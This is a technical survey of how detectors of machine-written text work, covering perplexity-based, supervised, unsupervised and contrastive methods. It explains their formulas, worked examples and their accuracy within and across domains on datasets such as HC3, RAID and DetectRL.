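# Contrastive, ensemble, token-level and unsupervised detectors of AI-written text: accuracy within and across domains

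## How detectors of machine-written text are built and scored

A detector of machine-written text is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, wrote a passage. Teachers run detectors on student essays, and publishers, employers and website moderators use them too. Without a detector, readers do poorly unless they know how the models tend to write. In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed 17 volunteers one answer at a time. On the English answers, frequent users of ChatGPT recognised 81% of its output, while people who had never heard of it recognised 48%.

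A detector trained on labelled examples from one source will often classify nearly all further texts from that source correctly, but such scores overstate how well it will do on other topics or other models. Researchers have tried four main ways to make detectors as accurate on unfamiliar text as on familiar text. All of them draw on two older techniques, which are measuring the probabilities that a language model assigns to text and training a neural network on labelled examples. In this work, the generator is the language model that wrote a machine text, and a domain is a kind of text, such as news, student essays or product reviews.

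### Predictability and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words and pieces of rarer ones. Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A generator writes by picking one of these tokens, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Anyone with access to a model can also run it on existing text and record the probability it gave each token, given the tokens before it.

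Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. For a text of *T* tokens to which the model gave the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, compute it as

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{-(\ln p_1+\ln p_2+\cdots+\ln p_T)/T}$$

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, with lower values meaning more predictable text. The formula averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, reverses the sign and exponentiates the result. If the model gave every token a probability of one fiftieth, the perplexity would be 50, so the number is roughly how many equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each step.

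Machine text tends to have low perplexity because generators mostly pick the tokens they rank as most likely. People use odd metaphors, slang and asides that a model would have ranked much lower. Using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Guo and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers clustered at low perplexities, while human answers to the same questions had a long tail of high ones. Baidya and colleagues used the same model and collection of answers and measured a median perplexity of 44.31 for people and 11.35 for ChatGPT. The gap was narrower, at 40.43 against 17.99, when they had the open model Mistral-7B answer questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (the ELI5 dataset). In both cases, the model that supplies the probabilities, called the scoring model, was different from the generator. This is often unavoidable because many generators are closed to outsiders.

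Some generators, however, produce less predictable text than people do. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports the mean perplexity of texts from 11 generators. With LLaMA 7B as the scoring model, human texts averaged 9.09 and ChatGPT's 3.39, but those of MPT-30B, an open model, averaged 14.0. A detector that equates predictability with machine authorship would tend to rate MPT-30B's texts as more likely to be human than texts written by people. The comparison also depends on the scoring model. Texts from the generator Cohere were more predictable than human ones under LLaMA 7B (5.67 against 9.09) but slightly less predictable under GPT-2 XL (23.7 against 21.2).

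### The supervised baseline

Researchers usually compare a new detector with a fine-tuned encoder. An encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, is a language model that takes in a whole passage at once and turns it into vectors, whereas a generator continues the passage. To make a detector, researchers add a small output layer with two classes, human and machine, and train the whole network further on labelled texts. Baidya and colleagues did this with five encoders, and after one pass through the training data, four of them had an in-domain AUROC above 0.99 (defined below; 1 is perfect).

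Training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, give it for their BERT baseline:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}=-\left[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Here *y* is the true label, 1 for machine and 0 for human, and *p* is the detector's estimated probability that the text is machine-written. Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each text. The loss is largest when the detector is confident and wrong. For example, a machine text adds 0.11 to the loss if *p* = 0.9 and 2.30 if *p* = 0.1.

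A detector can lower its training loss by using any feature that separates the human and machine texts in its training set, even one unrelated to machine authorship in general. Length is a well-known example. Generators' answers tend to be longer than people's, so a classifier can do well using length alone. Baidya and colleagues therefore matched each human answer with a machine answer whose word count was within 20% of it.

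The baseline is hard to outperform on text from the sources it was trained on. In *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) asked annotators with a background in language processing to judge texts one at a time. The annotators were right on 77% of Reddit answers and 72% of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. An encoder trained on the same sources reached 99.6% and 100%.

### Four approaches, and their overlap

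Unsupervised detectors, also called zero-shot or training-free detectors, use no labelled texts. They compute a score from the probabilities a language model assigns to the text, and the simplest such score is perplexity. They are appealing because they have no training set to overfit.

Contrastive training also uses labeled texts, but it trains the model to place texts of the same class close together in a vector space and texts of different classes far apart. The detector then classifies a new passage by the texts or class averages nearest to it.

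A token-level detector gives each token its own score or label. These can mark the machine-written stretches of a mixed document, or a further step can combine them into one verdict for the whole document.

An ensemble runs several detectors and combines their scores. This helps to the extent that the detectors make mistakes on different texts, because accurate scores can then outweigh a wrong one.

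These types overlap, and a single detector can feed token scores from a language model into a contrastively trained network. Simpler hybrids are common. Wang and colleagues counted how many tokens of a text fell among a model's 10, 100 or 1,000 most likely choices and trained a logistic regression on the counts. Baidya and colleagues trained a classifier on more than 60 stylistic features, including how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence. Both detectors are supervised, but they rely partly on the same predictability that unsupervised detectors use.

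This report does not cover watermarking, which plants a hidden statistical pattern in a generator's output and works only if the generator's provider cooperates. *DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) excludes it from its comparison because most models in real use are closed to outsiders, and *DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual successor, excludes it for the same reason.

### From scores to error rates

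A detector gives each text a score and flags the text as machine-written if the score is at or above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of machine texts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. Accuracy is the share of all texts, human and machine, that it classifies correctly.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human text, so it needs no threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Below 0.5, the detector more often scores the human text higher. For example, *SV-Detect* (2026) lists an AUROC of 0.392 for Fast-DetectGPT, an unsupervised detector, on news articles.

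Suppose a detector scores 100 human and 100 machine texts. Of the human texts, 70 score 0.1, 25 score 0.5 and 5 score 0.8. Of the machine texts, 10 score 0.2, 40 score 0.6 and 50 score 0.9. Three thresholds then give these results:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.95 |
| 0.55 | 90% | 5% | 92.5% | 0.95 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 0% | 75% | 0.95 |

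The AUROC is the share of all 10,000 pairs of one machine and one human text in which the machine text scores higher. The 50 top-scoring machine texts score higher than all 100 human texts, the next 40 score higher than 95 of them, and the last 10 score higher than 70. That makes 9,500 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.95. Moving the threshold doesn't change any of these comparisons.

When a detector's scores drift on unfamiliar text, its accuracy can fall much more than its AUROC. Baidya and colleagues trained a RoBERTa encoder on ChatGPT's answers and tested it on ELI5. Its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.974, while its accuracy fell from 97% to 80%.

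Accuracy also depends on the ratio of machine to human texts in the test. In one comparison by Sandhan and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of machine texts and 0.35% of human ones, and its accuracy was 34.63%. These figures imply that the test had about two machine texts for every human one. With equal numbers of each, the same error rates would have given an accuracy of 51%, although the detector would still have missed 98% of machine texts.

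Because a false accusation can do serious harm, Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flags 5% of human texts, then compare the share of machine texts each detector catches. They call this share accuracy, but it is the TPR at a fixed FPR. One commercial detector, ZeroGPT, could not meet the 5% target because its FPR never fell below 16.9%. Wu and colleagues report AUROC and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged texts that a machine wrote. Like accuracy, F1 depends on the threshold.

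### The datasets that recur

HC3, a collection that Guo and colleagues published in January 2023, pairs human and ChatGPT answers to 24,322 English and 12,853 Chinese questions. Most of the English questions come from Reddit, and smaller portions cover finance, medicine, computing and general knowledge.

*CHEAT* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that contains only abstracts of computer-science papers, 15,395 written by people and 35,304 that involve ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote some of the latter from only a title and keywords and produced others by polishing a human abstract. The rest mix polished sentences with the originals. Because of the imbalance, a detector that flagged every abstract would be about 70% accurate.

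M4, also from 2023, is broader. Wang and colleagues collected 35,798 human texts and about 112,000 machine texts in seven languages. The English part covers Wikipedia, Reddit, the how-to site WikiHow, arXiv abstracts and peer reviews. The six generators include ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open model BLOOMz.

RAID followed in 2024 and is by far the largest of these datasets. Dugan and colleagues used 11 generators, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to write texts in eight domains, including news, recipes and poetry. They varied how the generators picked tokens, then altered the results with 11 evasion tactics, such as misspellings and look-alike characters, producing over 6 million texts in all.

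DetectRL, from the same year, covers four domains (arXiv abstracts, news, short stories and Yelp reviews) and four generators (GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2). Wu and colleagues used human texts from before ChatGPT's release. To imitate what users do to machine text, they paraphrased it, added typing errors, or replaced a quarter of it with human sentences.

All these generators are several years old, but researchers still use the datasets. *SV-Detect* tests on both DetectRL and RAID. *SPADE* (November 2026) also uses RAID and separates cases where training and test data share a family of generators from cases where they do not.

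### Three ways for the text to change

An in-domain test uses texts from the same source as the training data. In an out-of-domain test, at least three things can change, and some may be harder for a detector to handle than others.

In a cross-domain test, the domain changes but the generator stays the same. For example, a detector trained on ChatGPT's Wikipedia articles might be tested on ChatGPT's Reddit answers.

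A cross-generator test gives a detector the same kind of text it was trained on, but written by a different model. The effect on accuracy depends on the pair of models. Wang and colleagues found that detectors trained on Cohere's text did about as well on ChatGPT's text as on Cohere's. When BLOOMz wrote only the training text or only the test text, most accuracies were 50% or lower, no better than random guessing.

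The writing task or the language can also change between training and testing. Yu and colleagues tested a detector that others had trained on HC3's questions and answers. Its AUROC was 0.976 on abstracts that ChatGPT wrote from a title and keywords, but 0.644 on human abstracts that ChatGPT had polished. Wang and colleagues trained a multilingual encoder on English alone. It was 96.5% accurate on Arabic Wikipedia texts but 57.7% accurate on Urdu news.

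Many published tests change more than one of these at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a drop in performance. Baidya and colleagues tried to separate them. They trained encoders on HC3 and tested them against five unfamiliar generators, once with HC3's questions and once with ELI5's. Their DeBERTa encoder had an AUROC of 0.923 against the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on HC3. On ELI5 it scored between 0.499 and 0.607, whichever generator had written the answers. The researchers conclude that a new domain reduces performance more than a new generator does.

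Of the 23,363 question-answer pairs in their version of HC3, 16,153 come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so the domain was not very new in topic or genre. Yet the encoder gave human answers a mean score of 0.85 in ELI5 and 0.22 in HC3. Differences in how researchers collected or cleaned the two sets may explain part of the collapse.

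## Unsupervised scoring by predictability

An encoder trained on HC3 can learn how researchers cleaned that dataset as well as how ChatGPT writes. Unsupervised detectors avoid this problem because they aren't trained on labelled collections. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim that these detectors are immune to the drop in performance that trained classifiers suffer in new domains.

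The argument for scoring by predictability is that a language model learns from the writing of a great many people and favours the tokens that usually follow in a given context, while an individual chooses words to express a meaning and has no particular leaning towards the likely ones. If that is right, the difference should appear in news, stories and exam answers, provided the scoring model has learned from that kind of text. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) suggests why it should also hold across generators. Modern models have nearly identical components and probably learned from much of the same web text, so one model can be used to score text generated by another.

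The scores below differ in what they compare a text's token probabilities with.

### Log-likelihood and log-rank

The mean log-likelihood makes no comparison at all. It is the logarithm of perplexity with its sign reversed:

$$\text{log-likelihood}(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position *t*, $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and *p* is the scoring model's probability. Higher values suggest that a machine wrote the text.

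Log-rank uses each token's place in the model's list of candidates, sorted from most to least likely:

$$\text{log-rank}(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln r_t$$

The most likely token has rank 1 and adds nothing to the sum, so lower values suggest machine-written text. Rank does not account for the token's probability, so a top candidate with a probability of 0.9 counts the same as one with a probability of 0.2.

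A text's predictability depends on its subject as well as its author, which weakens both scores. For example, a routine memo written by a person can be more predictable than a fantasy story written by a machine.

### DetectGPT

DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. A second model, T5, replaces about 15% of the tokens with plausible alternatives and repeats this to produce around a hundred versions. The scoring model then computes the log-probability of the original and of every version, and the detector subtracts the versions' average from the original's value:

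$$d(x)=\ln p(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\ln p(\tilde{x})\right]$$

The symbol $\tilde{x}$ stands for an altered version and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over versions. A generator picks likely tokens, so most changes to its text make the text less likely, and *d* is positive. Changes to a human passage can raise or lower its probability, so *d* is near zero. Since the original and its versions share a subject, much of the subject's effect on probability cancels out.

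The method is slow because changing one token alters the probabilities of all the tokens after it, so the scoring model has to process every version of the text from the start. Bao and colleagues measured running times of about 22 hours for DetectGPT and 4 minutes for their own replacement on news articles from five generators.

### Fast-DetectGPT

That replacement leaves the passage as it is and compares each token with the other tokens that could have stood in its place. Reading the passage once is enough to score all the alternatives, because each prediction covers the whole vocabulary. The Fast-DetectGPT score is

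$$F(x)=\frac{\sum_{t}\left[\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu_t\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_{t}\sigma_t^2}}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the log-probability at position *t* if a sampling model had picked the token at random. The sampling model can be the scoring model itself or a second one.

When one model fills both roles, $-\mu_t$ is the entropy of its next-token prediction, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. An unlikely token therefore has little effect on the score where the prediction was uncertain.

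For example, one model might give three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at each position in a four-token text. The text contains the most probable candidate at three positions and the second most probable at the other.

1. The logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303. Weighted by the probabilities, their mean is −0.802 and their variance is 0.494.
2. The observed log-probabilities add up to 3 × (−0.357) − 1.609 = −2.679. The expected total is 4 × (−0.802) = −3.207.
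3. The difference is 0.528, and the standard deviation of the total is √(4 × 0.494) = 1.406.
4. The score is 0.528 / 1.406, or about 0.38.

If the same pattern continues for 400 tokens, the difference grows a hundredfold and the standard deviation only tenfold, so the score rises to about 3.8. Text drawn at random from the model's own probabilities would score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so a score of 0.38 is unremarkable, but 3.8 would almost never occur by chance. The example text differs from a random draw only in that the third candidate never appears and the other two appear slightly more often. Detecting such a slight pattern takes hundreds of tokens, so short texts are hard to classify.

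Bao and colleagues found that machine texts typically score around 3 and human texts around 0. The table gives the AUROC they measured for each score. In the first column, the model that generated the text also scored it. The other two columns cover ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are closed, so a small open model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, scored their text.

| Score | Five open generators | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
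| Log-likelihood | 0.868 | 0.936 | 0.821 |
| Log-rank | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.809 |
| DetectGPT | 0.955 | 0.822 | 0.623 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.989 | 0.962 | 0.906 |

When a surrogate model scored the text in place of the generator, DetectGPT did worse than plain log-likelihood, but Fast-DetectGPT still outperformed both. In tests on stories, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of those written by ChatGPT while wrongly flagging 1% of those written by humans.

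### Binoculars and the unusual prompt

Hans and colleagues use what they call the capybara problem to explain why a comparison is needed. A detector usually has to score a generator's answer without the prompt. If someone asks for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will pair words that seldom occur together. Those words are unsurprising given the prompt, but without it they make the text look as if an inventive person wrote it. GPT-4's answer to this request had a log-perplexity of 2.20 under the open model Falcon, well above the average for both human and machine texts.

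Their detector, Binoculars, divides the text's log-perplexity by its log cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to another model on the same text:

$$B(x)=\frac{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}q(v\mid x_{<t})\,\ln p(v\mid x_{<t})}$$

In the denominator, *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. The model *q* is Falcon-7B, and the scoring model *p* is Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of it trained to follow instructions. An unusual subject raises both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio measures how surprising the chosen tokens are compared with those a language model would predict at the same points. Binoculars classifies text that scores below 0.901 as machine-written. The capybara passage scores 0.73, so Binoculars classifies it correctly.

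Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT combine the same two quantities. Binoculars divides the text's average surprise by the cross-entropy between the two models, while the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT subtracts one from the other. If both models gave the probabilities in the worked example, the Binoculars score would be 0.670 / 0.802, or 0.84, whether the text had four tokens or 400. A longer text doesn't change this ratio but reduces the random variation around it.

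On news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at an FPR of 0.01%. Asking the generator to write like a pirate lowered Binoculars' recall by only one percentage point. Binoculars can mistake famous human texts for machine text when language models have largely memorised them, because memorised text is highly predictable. The US Constitution scores 0.76, and three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried fell on the machine side of the threshold. Binoculars also missed much of the machine text in Arabic, Bulgarian, Russian and Urdu, probably because Falcon writes those languages poorly.

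### Context perturbation discrepancy

These scores do worse on newer generators. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested them on GEN, a collection of texts from eight open models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. With the Falcon pair as scoring models, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.470 and Binoculars 0.464, both slightly worse than guessing. For one generator, GPT-OSS-20B, plain log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.028, which means the human text was more predictable in about 97% of pairs of one human and one AI text.

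Their own score, context perturbation discrepancy (CPD), measures how much a token's probability depends on the earlier text. A single model scores each token twice, once with everything that precedes it and once with only the token immediately before. The gain is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$g_t(v)=\ln p(v\mid x_{<t})-\ln p(v\mid x_{t-1})$$

CPD then subtracts the gain that the model expects at that position, $\bar{g}_t$, which is the average of $g_t(v)$ over all candidates, weighted by their full-context probabilities. The rest follows Fast-DetectGPT:

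$$\text{CPD}(x)=\frac{\sum_t\left[g_t(x_t)-\bar{g}_t\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_t\operatorname{Var}(g_t)}}$$

Suppose the full context gives three candidates probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the last token alone gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The gains are 0.56, −0.41 and −1.10, and the expected gain is 0.20. If the first candidate appears in the text, it adds 0.36 to the numerator, while the second would subtract 0.61. A high total means that the text's tokens had larger gains from the earlier context than expected, which Tang and colleagues treat as a sign of machine-written text.

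Without subtracting the expected gain, the AUROC on GEN falls from 0.942 to 0.584. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation changes it by less than 0.001. CPD caught an average of 79.6% of machine texts at a 5% FPR across GEN, the English part of DetectRL-X, and HART (a collection of original and edited texts), compared with 42.2% for Fast-DetectGPT and 39.6% for Binoculars.

Tang and colleagues tested the effect of length by cutting texts of at least 256 tokens to three sizes. The table shows the TPR at a 5% FPR, averaged over the same three collections.

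| Score | 64 tokens | 128 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPD | 39.90% | 62.78% | 80.05% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 30.64% | 45.10% | 44.53% |
| Binoculars | 30.65% | 44.87% | 44.96% |

CPD's recall doubles between 64 and 256 tokens, as expected from the worked example, while the older scores stop improving at 128. Extra length magnifies any average difference between human and machine texts, so it helps only if that difference exists and is in the direction the detector assumes. On GEN, machine tokens were on average slightly less likely, relative to expectation, than human tokens, and Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.610 at 64 tokens to 0.539 at 256.

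CPD also keeps some of its accuracy after machine text is edited. HART includes machine drafts that a model, a tool or a person rewrote to sound human. At a 5% FPR, CPD detected 73.7% of these, and Fast-DetectGPT detected 38.9%. But on the small subset that people had rewritten, Fast-DetectGPT detected 80.2% and CPD 69.3%.

CPD's recall depends heavily on how a text has been edited. On DetectRL-X, it was 65.6% for unedited machine texts, 99.9% for those a model had expanded, 44.9% for those a model had polished, and 21.4% for Tang and colleagues' versions with characters deleted. Deleting characters takes no skill, so anyone who wants to evade the detector could do it.

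### Local entropy fluctuations

Wang, Rushing and colleagues attribute the poor performance of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars to the use of instructions in prompts. Many earlier tests had a generator continue the opening of a human text, whereas people usually give a chatbot an instruction. When OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct continued the same openings with an instruction rather than without one, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC fell from 0.715 to 0.515. With the instruction, the machine texts were about as surprising as before on most datasets, but the cross-entropy between the two scoring models was lower, which moved the machine texts' scores towards the human ones.

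Their alternative uses only entropy, the model's uncertainty at each position before it reads the next token. It draws on the uniform information density hypothesis from psycholinguistics, which holds that people spread information evenly so that others can follow. Language models tend to alternate between long predictable stretches and a few points where several continuations are plausible. Machine text should therefore show sharper peaks than human text when its entropy is plotted token by token.

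The score, called the relative peak prominence rate (RelPPR), adds up how far the peaks stand out and divides by the total entropy:

$$\text{RelPPR}(x)=\frac{\sum_{\text{peaks }t}\text{prominence}(t)}{\sum_{t}h_t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the entropy at position *t*, and a peak is any position with higher entropy than both its neighbours. To find a peak's prominence, one moves left and right until reaching a higher point or the end of the text, and notes the lowest value on each side. The prominence is the peak's height above the higher of these two low points.

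For the entropies 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, the peaks have prominences of 2 and 1. The total entropy is 8, so the score is 3/8, or 0.375. The sequence 1.4, 1.9, 1.6, 1.7, 1.4 also totals 8, but its peaks have prominences of only 0.5 and 0.1, so its score is 0.075. The detector would rate the first sequence as more likely to come from a machine.

With the small model Qwen3.5-2B as the scorer, RelPPR had a mean AUROC of 0.871 across seven datasets and five generators, all working from instructions. Fast-DetectGPT had 0.588 and Binoculars 0.599. Mean entropy alone reached 0.812, while the peaks without the division by entropy reached 0.597. Much of RelPPR's success could therefore come from the lower entropy of the scorer's predictions on machine texts, with the peaks adding a smaller improvement.

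RelPPR's worst result was an AUROC of 0.563 on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions and answers. Wang, Rushing and colleagues attribute this to the specialised vocabulary in the human answers. The length of these answers may also have contributed, since they averaged about 33 tokens, compared with 200 for the texts in most of the other datasets.

*Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (Luo, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that human text fluctuates more, which seems to conflict with the claim from the same year that machine text does. The results differ because Luo and colleagues track the log-probability of the token the writer chose, while RelPPR tracks the model's uncertainty (entropy) before that choice. When a person uses a rare word where the model was confident, the log-probability drops sharply but the entropy stays low. Human text can therefore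 fluctuate more in log-probability even if it fluctuates less in entropy.

Luo and colleagues also tested how the generator's temperature affects such scores. Raising this setting makes the generator pick unlikely tokens more often. On news, every score they tried became less accurate as the temperature rose. Above a temperature of about 1.2, machine text could fluctuate more than human text, which reversed the ranking. Scores based on fluctuation lost accuracy more slowly than log-likelihood did, but they were weak on 30-word texts, which may contain too few surprising tokens to measure.

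### Dependence on the scoring model

An unsupervised detector still needs a scoring model, and the choice of model can matter more than the formula. *SPADE* compares three pairs of scoring models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version, on RAID and EvoBench. EvoBench contains texts from successive versions of several generators. The table gives the AUROC, followed by the TPR at a 5% FPR.

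| Score and scoring model | EvoBench | RAID |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, Qwen3-8B | 0.736 / 30.1% | 0.670 / 24.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.864 / 55.6% | 0.869 / 62.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, Falcon-7B | 0.821 / 51.3% | 0.852 / 38.0% |
| Binoculars, Qwen3-8B | 0.732 / 33.4% | 0.719 / 37.1% |
| Binoculars, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.860 / 56.9% | 0.895 / 70.1% |
| Binoculars, Falcon-7B | 0.823 / 52.3% | 0.893 / 67.5% |

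Qwen3-8B is the newest of the three models and gives the worst results for both scores. *SPADE* tentatively attributes this to Qwen3-8B's training for reasoning and instruction-following, which may have changed the probability patterns these scores rely on. But the best model depends on the formula. Qwen3-8B is the best choice for plain log-likelihood, which caught 49.3% of EvoBench's machine texts with Qwen3-8B and 29.1% with Falcon-7B.

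RelPPR's accuracy also depends on the scoring model. On instructed texts from OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, its AUROC was 0.887 with Qwen3.5-2B, against 0.515 for Fast-DetectGPT. With Falcon-7B, RelPPR fell to 0.602 and Fast-DetectGPT rose to 0.825. Since Fast-DetectGPT did fairly well on the same texts with a different scoring model, instructions cannot fully explain the failures that Wang, Rushing and colleagues describe. The results on GEN show that switching to Falcon does not always help.

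One approach is to look for scores that work well with many scoring models. RelPPR ranked first with seven of the nine scoring models its developers tried. CPD beat five other single-model scores on GEN with each of five scoring models, although its TPR at a 5% FPR ranged from 59.2% with Falcon-7B-Instruct to 80.3% with Falcon-7B. Instruction tuning, the only difference between these two models, hardly changed CPD's average for machine texts but raised its average for human texts from 0.06 to 1.49.

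Another approach is to use a scoring model closer to the generator. When Wang, Rushing and colleagues used the generator and its base version for scoring, Binoculars reached a mean AUROC of 0.900. RelPPR fell to 0.727 in the same setup, so access to the generator does not improve every score. For closed models, *Glimpse* (2024) describes a way to estimate the part of the probability distribution that a detector cannot access. Fast-DetectGPT can then use a proprietary model for scoring with no change to its formula. This helps most when users have a good idea of which model wrote the text, but many do not.

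### Learning a substitute for the prompt

*SPADE* also introduces a detector of its own, which gives up the ban on labelled texts but keeps the scoring model unchanged. Like Binoculars, it addresses the missing prompt. It starts from a quantity called pointwise mutual information, which measures how much a context *c* raises the log-probability of a text:

$$\text{PMI}(x,c)=\ln p(x\mid c)-\ln p(x)$$

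With the generic instruction "Make this text more formal and professional:" placed before each text as context, this quantity separated human from machine texts better than log-likelihood did.

SPADE replaces the hand-written instruction with two soft prompts, one for machine text and one for human text. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors, 64 in this case, that the model reads as if they were tokens. They need not correspond to any real words, so training can adjust them freely. To train the prompt for one class, SPADE minimises

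$$\mathcal{L}=C(x_{\text{own}})+\max\left(0,\;1+C(x_{\text{own}})-C(x_{\text{other}})\right)$$

where *C* is the negative log-likelihood of a text when that prompt comes before it. The first term rewards a prompt for making texts of its own class likely. The second penalises it unless it explains them better than texts of the other class by a margin of 1. To classify a new text, the detector subtracts the log-probability under the human prompt from the log-probability under the machine prompt.

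The training data were 32,326 pairs of human and machine texts from MIRAGE, which covers nine families of generators. With Qwen3-8B as the scoring model, SPADE detected 92.9% of the machine texts in EvoBench and 84.0% in RAID at a 5% FPR. Without the second term of the loss, the average over the two collections falls from 88.5% to 65.9%.

Training reduces the dependence on the scoring model but does not remove it. With Falcon-7B, SPADE's TPR on RAID was 66.9%, slightly below the 67.5% Binoculars achieved without training. On paraphrased machine texts, SPADE's TPR fell to 40.6% even with Qwen3-8B. SPADE also does worse on generators without instruction tuning. For three model families in RAID, its mean AUROC was 0.944 on the instruction-tuned versions and 0.776 on the base versions, perhaps because it was trained only on the former.

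### The need for a threshold

Choosing a threshold usually takes labelled texts. The Binoculars threshold of 0.901 comes from a set of reference datasets, and Tang and colleagues set theirs with 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts from GEN. Labelled texts also guide less visible decisions. Tang and colleagues used the same GEN texts to choose one preceding token over two, four or eight, and Bao and colleagues chose GPT-Neo for scoring because it did best among three candidates. These detectors are "training-free" in the sense that the scoring model's weights are not trained, but developers still tune the rest of the detector to some extent.

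Defenders can answer that a threshold and a context length are only two numbers, so they can't store the quirks of a dataset the way an encoder's millions of weights can. Setting a threshold for a chosen FPR also requires only human texts, which are plentiful from the years before ChatGPT. To flag at most 5% of human essays, a school can score a few hundred old essays and set the threshold just above the lowest 95% of scores.

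This answer works only if the old essays resemble the new ones, because a threshold set on one collection can miss its target FPR on another. The recall figures in this section mostly avoid this problem because the researchers set the threshold for a 5% FPR using human texts from each test collection. A user with unfamiliar texts has no such set, so Tang and colleagues advise checking the threshold on human writing from the setting where the detector will be used.

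## Contrastive training of writing-style representations

Contrastive detectors, unlike unsupervised ones, use many labels. An ordinary classifier uses labels to learn one boundary between human and machine text, whereas a contrastive detector treats detection as a problem of authorship. Authors keep their habits of punctuation, syntax and word choice when they change subject, and generators may have such habits too. *DeTeCtive* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one behind HC3) therefore proposes treating each generator as an author, so its vector space should group texts by author as well as by class.

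An ordinary classifier has to give the same label to text from GPT-4 and text from a small open model that writes quite differently. In a style space, the two can occupy separate regions, and text from a new generator may fall near text from related models. A style space should also carry over to new domains, because an author's habits need not change with the subject. However, this depends on the encoder representing style, which the loss function does not define.

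### The InfoNCE loss

The encoder turns each text into a vector. The similarity of two texts is usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each training step compares one text, the anchor, with a positive that should lie close to it and with several negatives that should lie further away. The most common contrastive loss, InfoNCE, is

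$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{k}e^{s^{-}_{k}/\tau}}$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the anchor's similarity to the positive, $s^{-}_{k}$ is its similarity to negative number *k*, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which is unrelated to the generator setting of the same name. The loss approaches zero when the positive is much more similar to the anchor than any negative.

Suppose the similarity is 0.9 to the positive and 0.2 and 0.1 to two negatives.

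1. At a temperature of 0.1, the three exponentials are $e^{9}=8103$, $e^{2}=7.39$ and $e^{1}=2.72$. The fraction is 0.999 and the loss is about 0.001.
2. At a temperature of 1, they are $e^{0.9}=2.46$, $e^{0.2}=1.22$ and $e^{0.1}=1.11$. The fraction is 0.514 and the loss is about 0.67.

At a temperature of 0.1, the encoder has little left to learn from this example, while at 1 training would keep pushing the texts apart. A low temperature concentrates training on the negatives that most resemble the positive. If the first negative had a similarity of 0.85 instead of 0.2, the loss would rise from 0.001 to 0.47 at a temperature of 0.1, but only from 0.67 to 0.88 at 1. Detectors tend to use low temperatures. *DETree* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.07.

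InfoNCE does not need labels, since the positive can be a second version of the anchor. The supervised contrastive loss uses labels, and its positives are all the other texts in the training batch from the anchor's class. The usual form computes a term like the one above for each positive and averages the results. DeTeCtive instead averages the positives' similarities to the anchor and replaces $s^{+}$ with that average.

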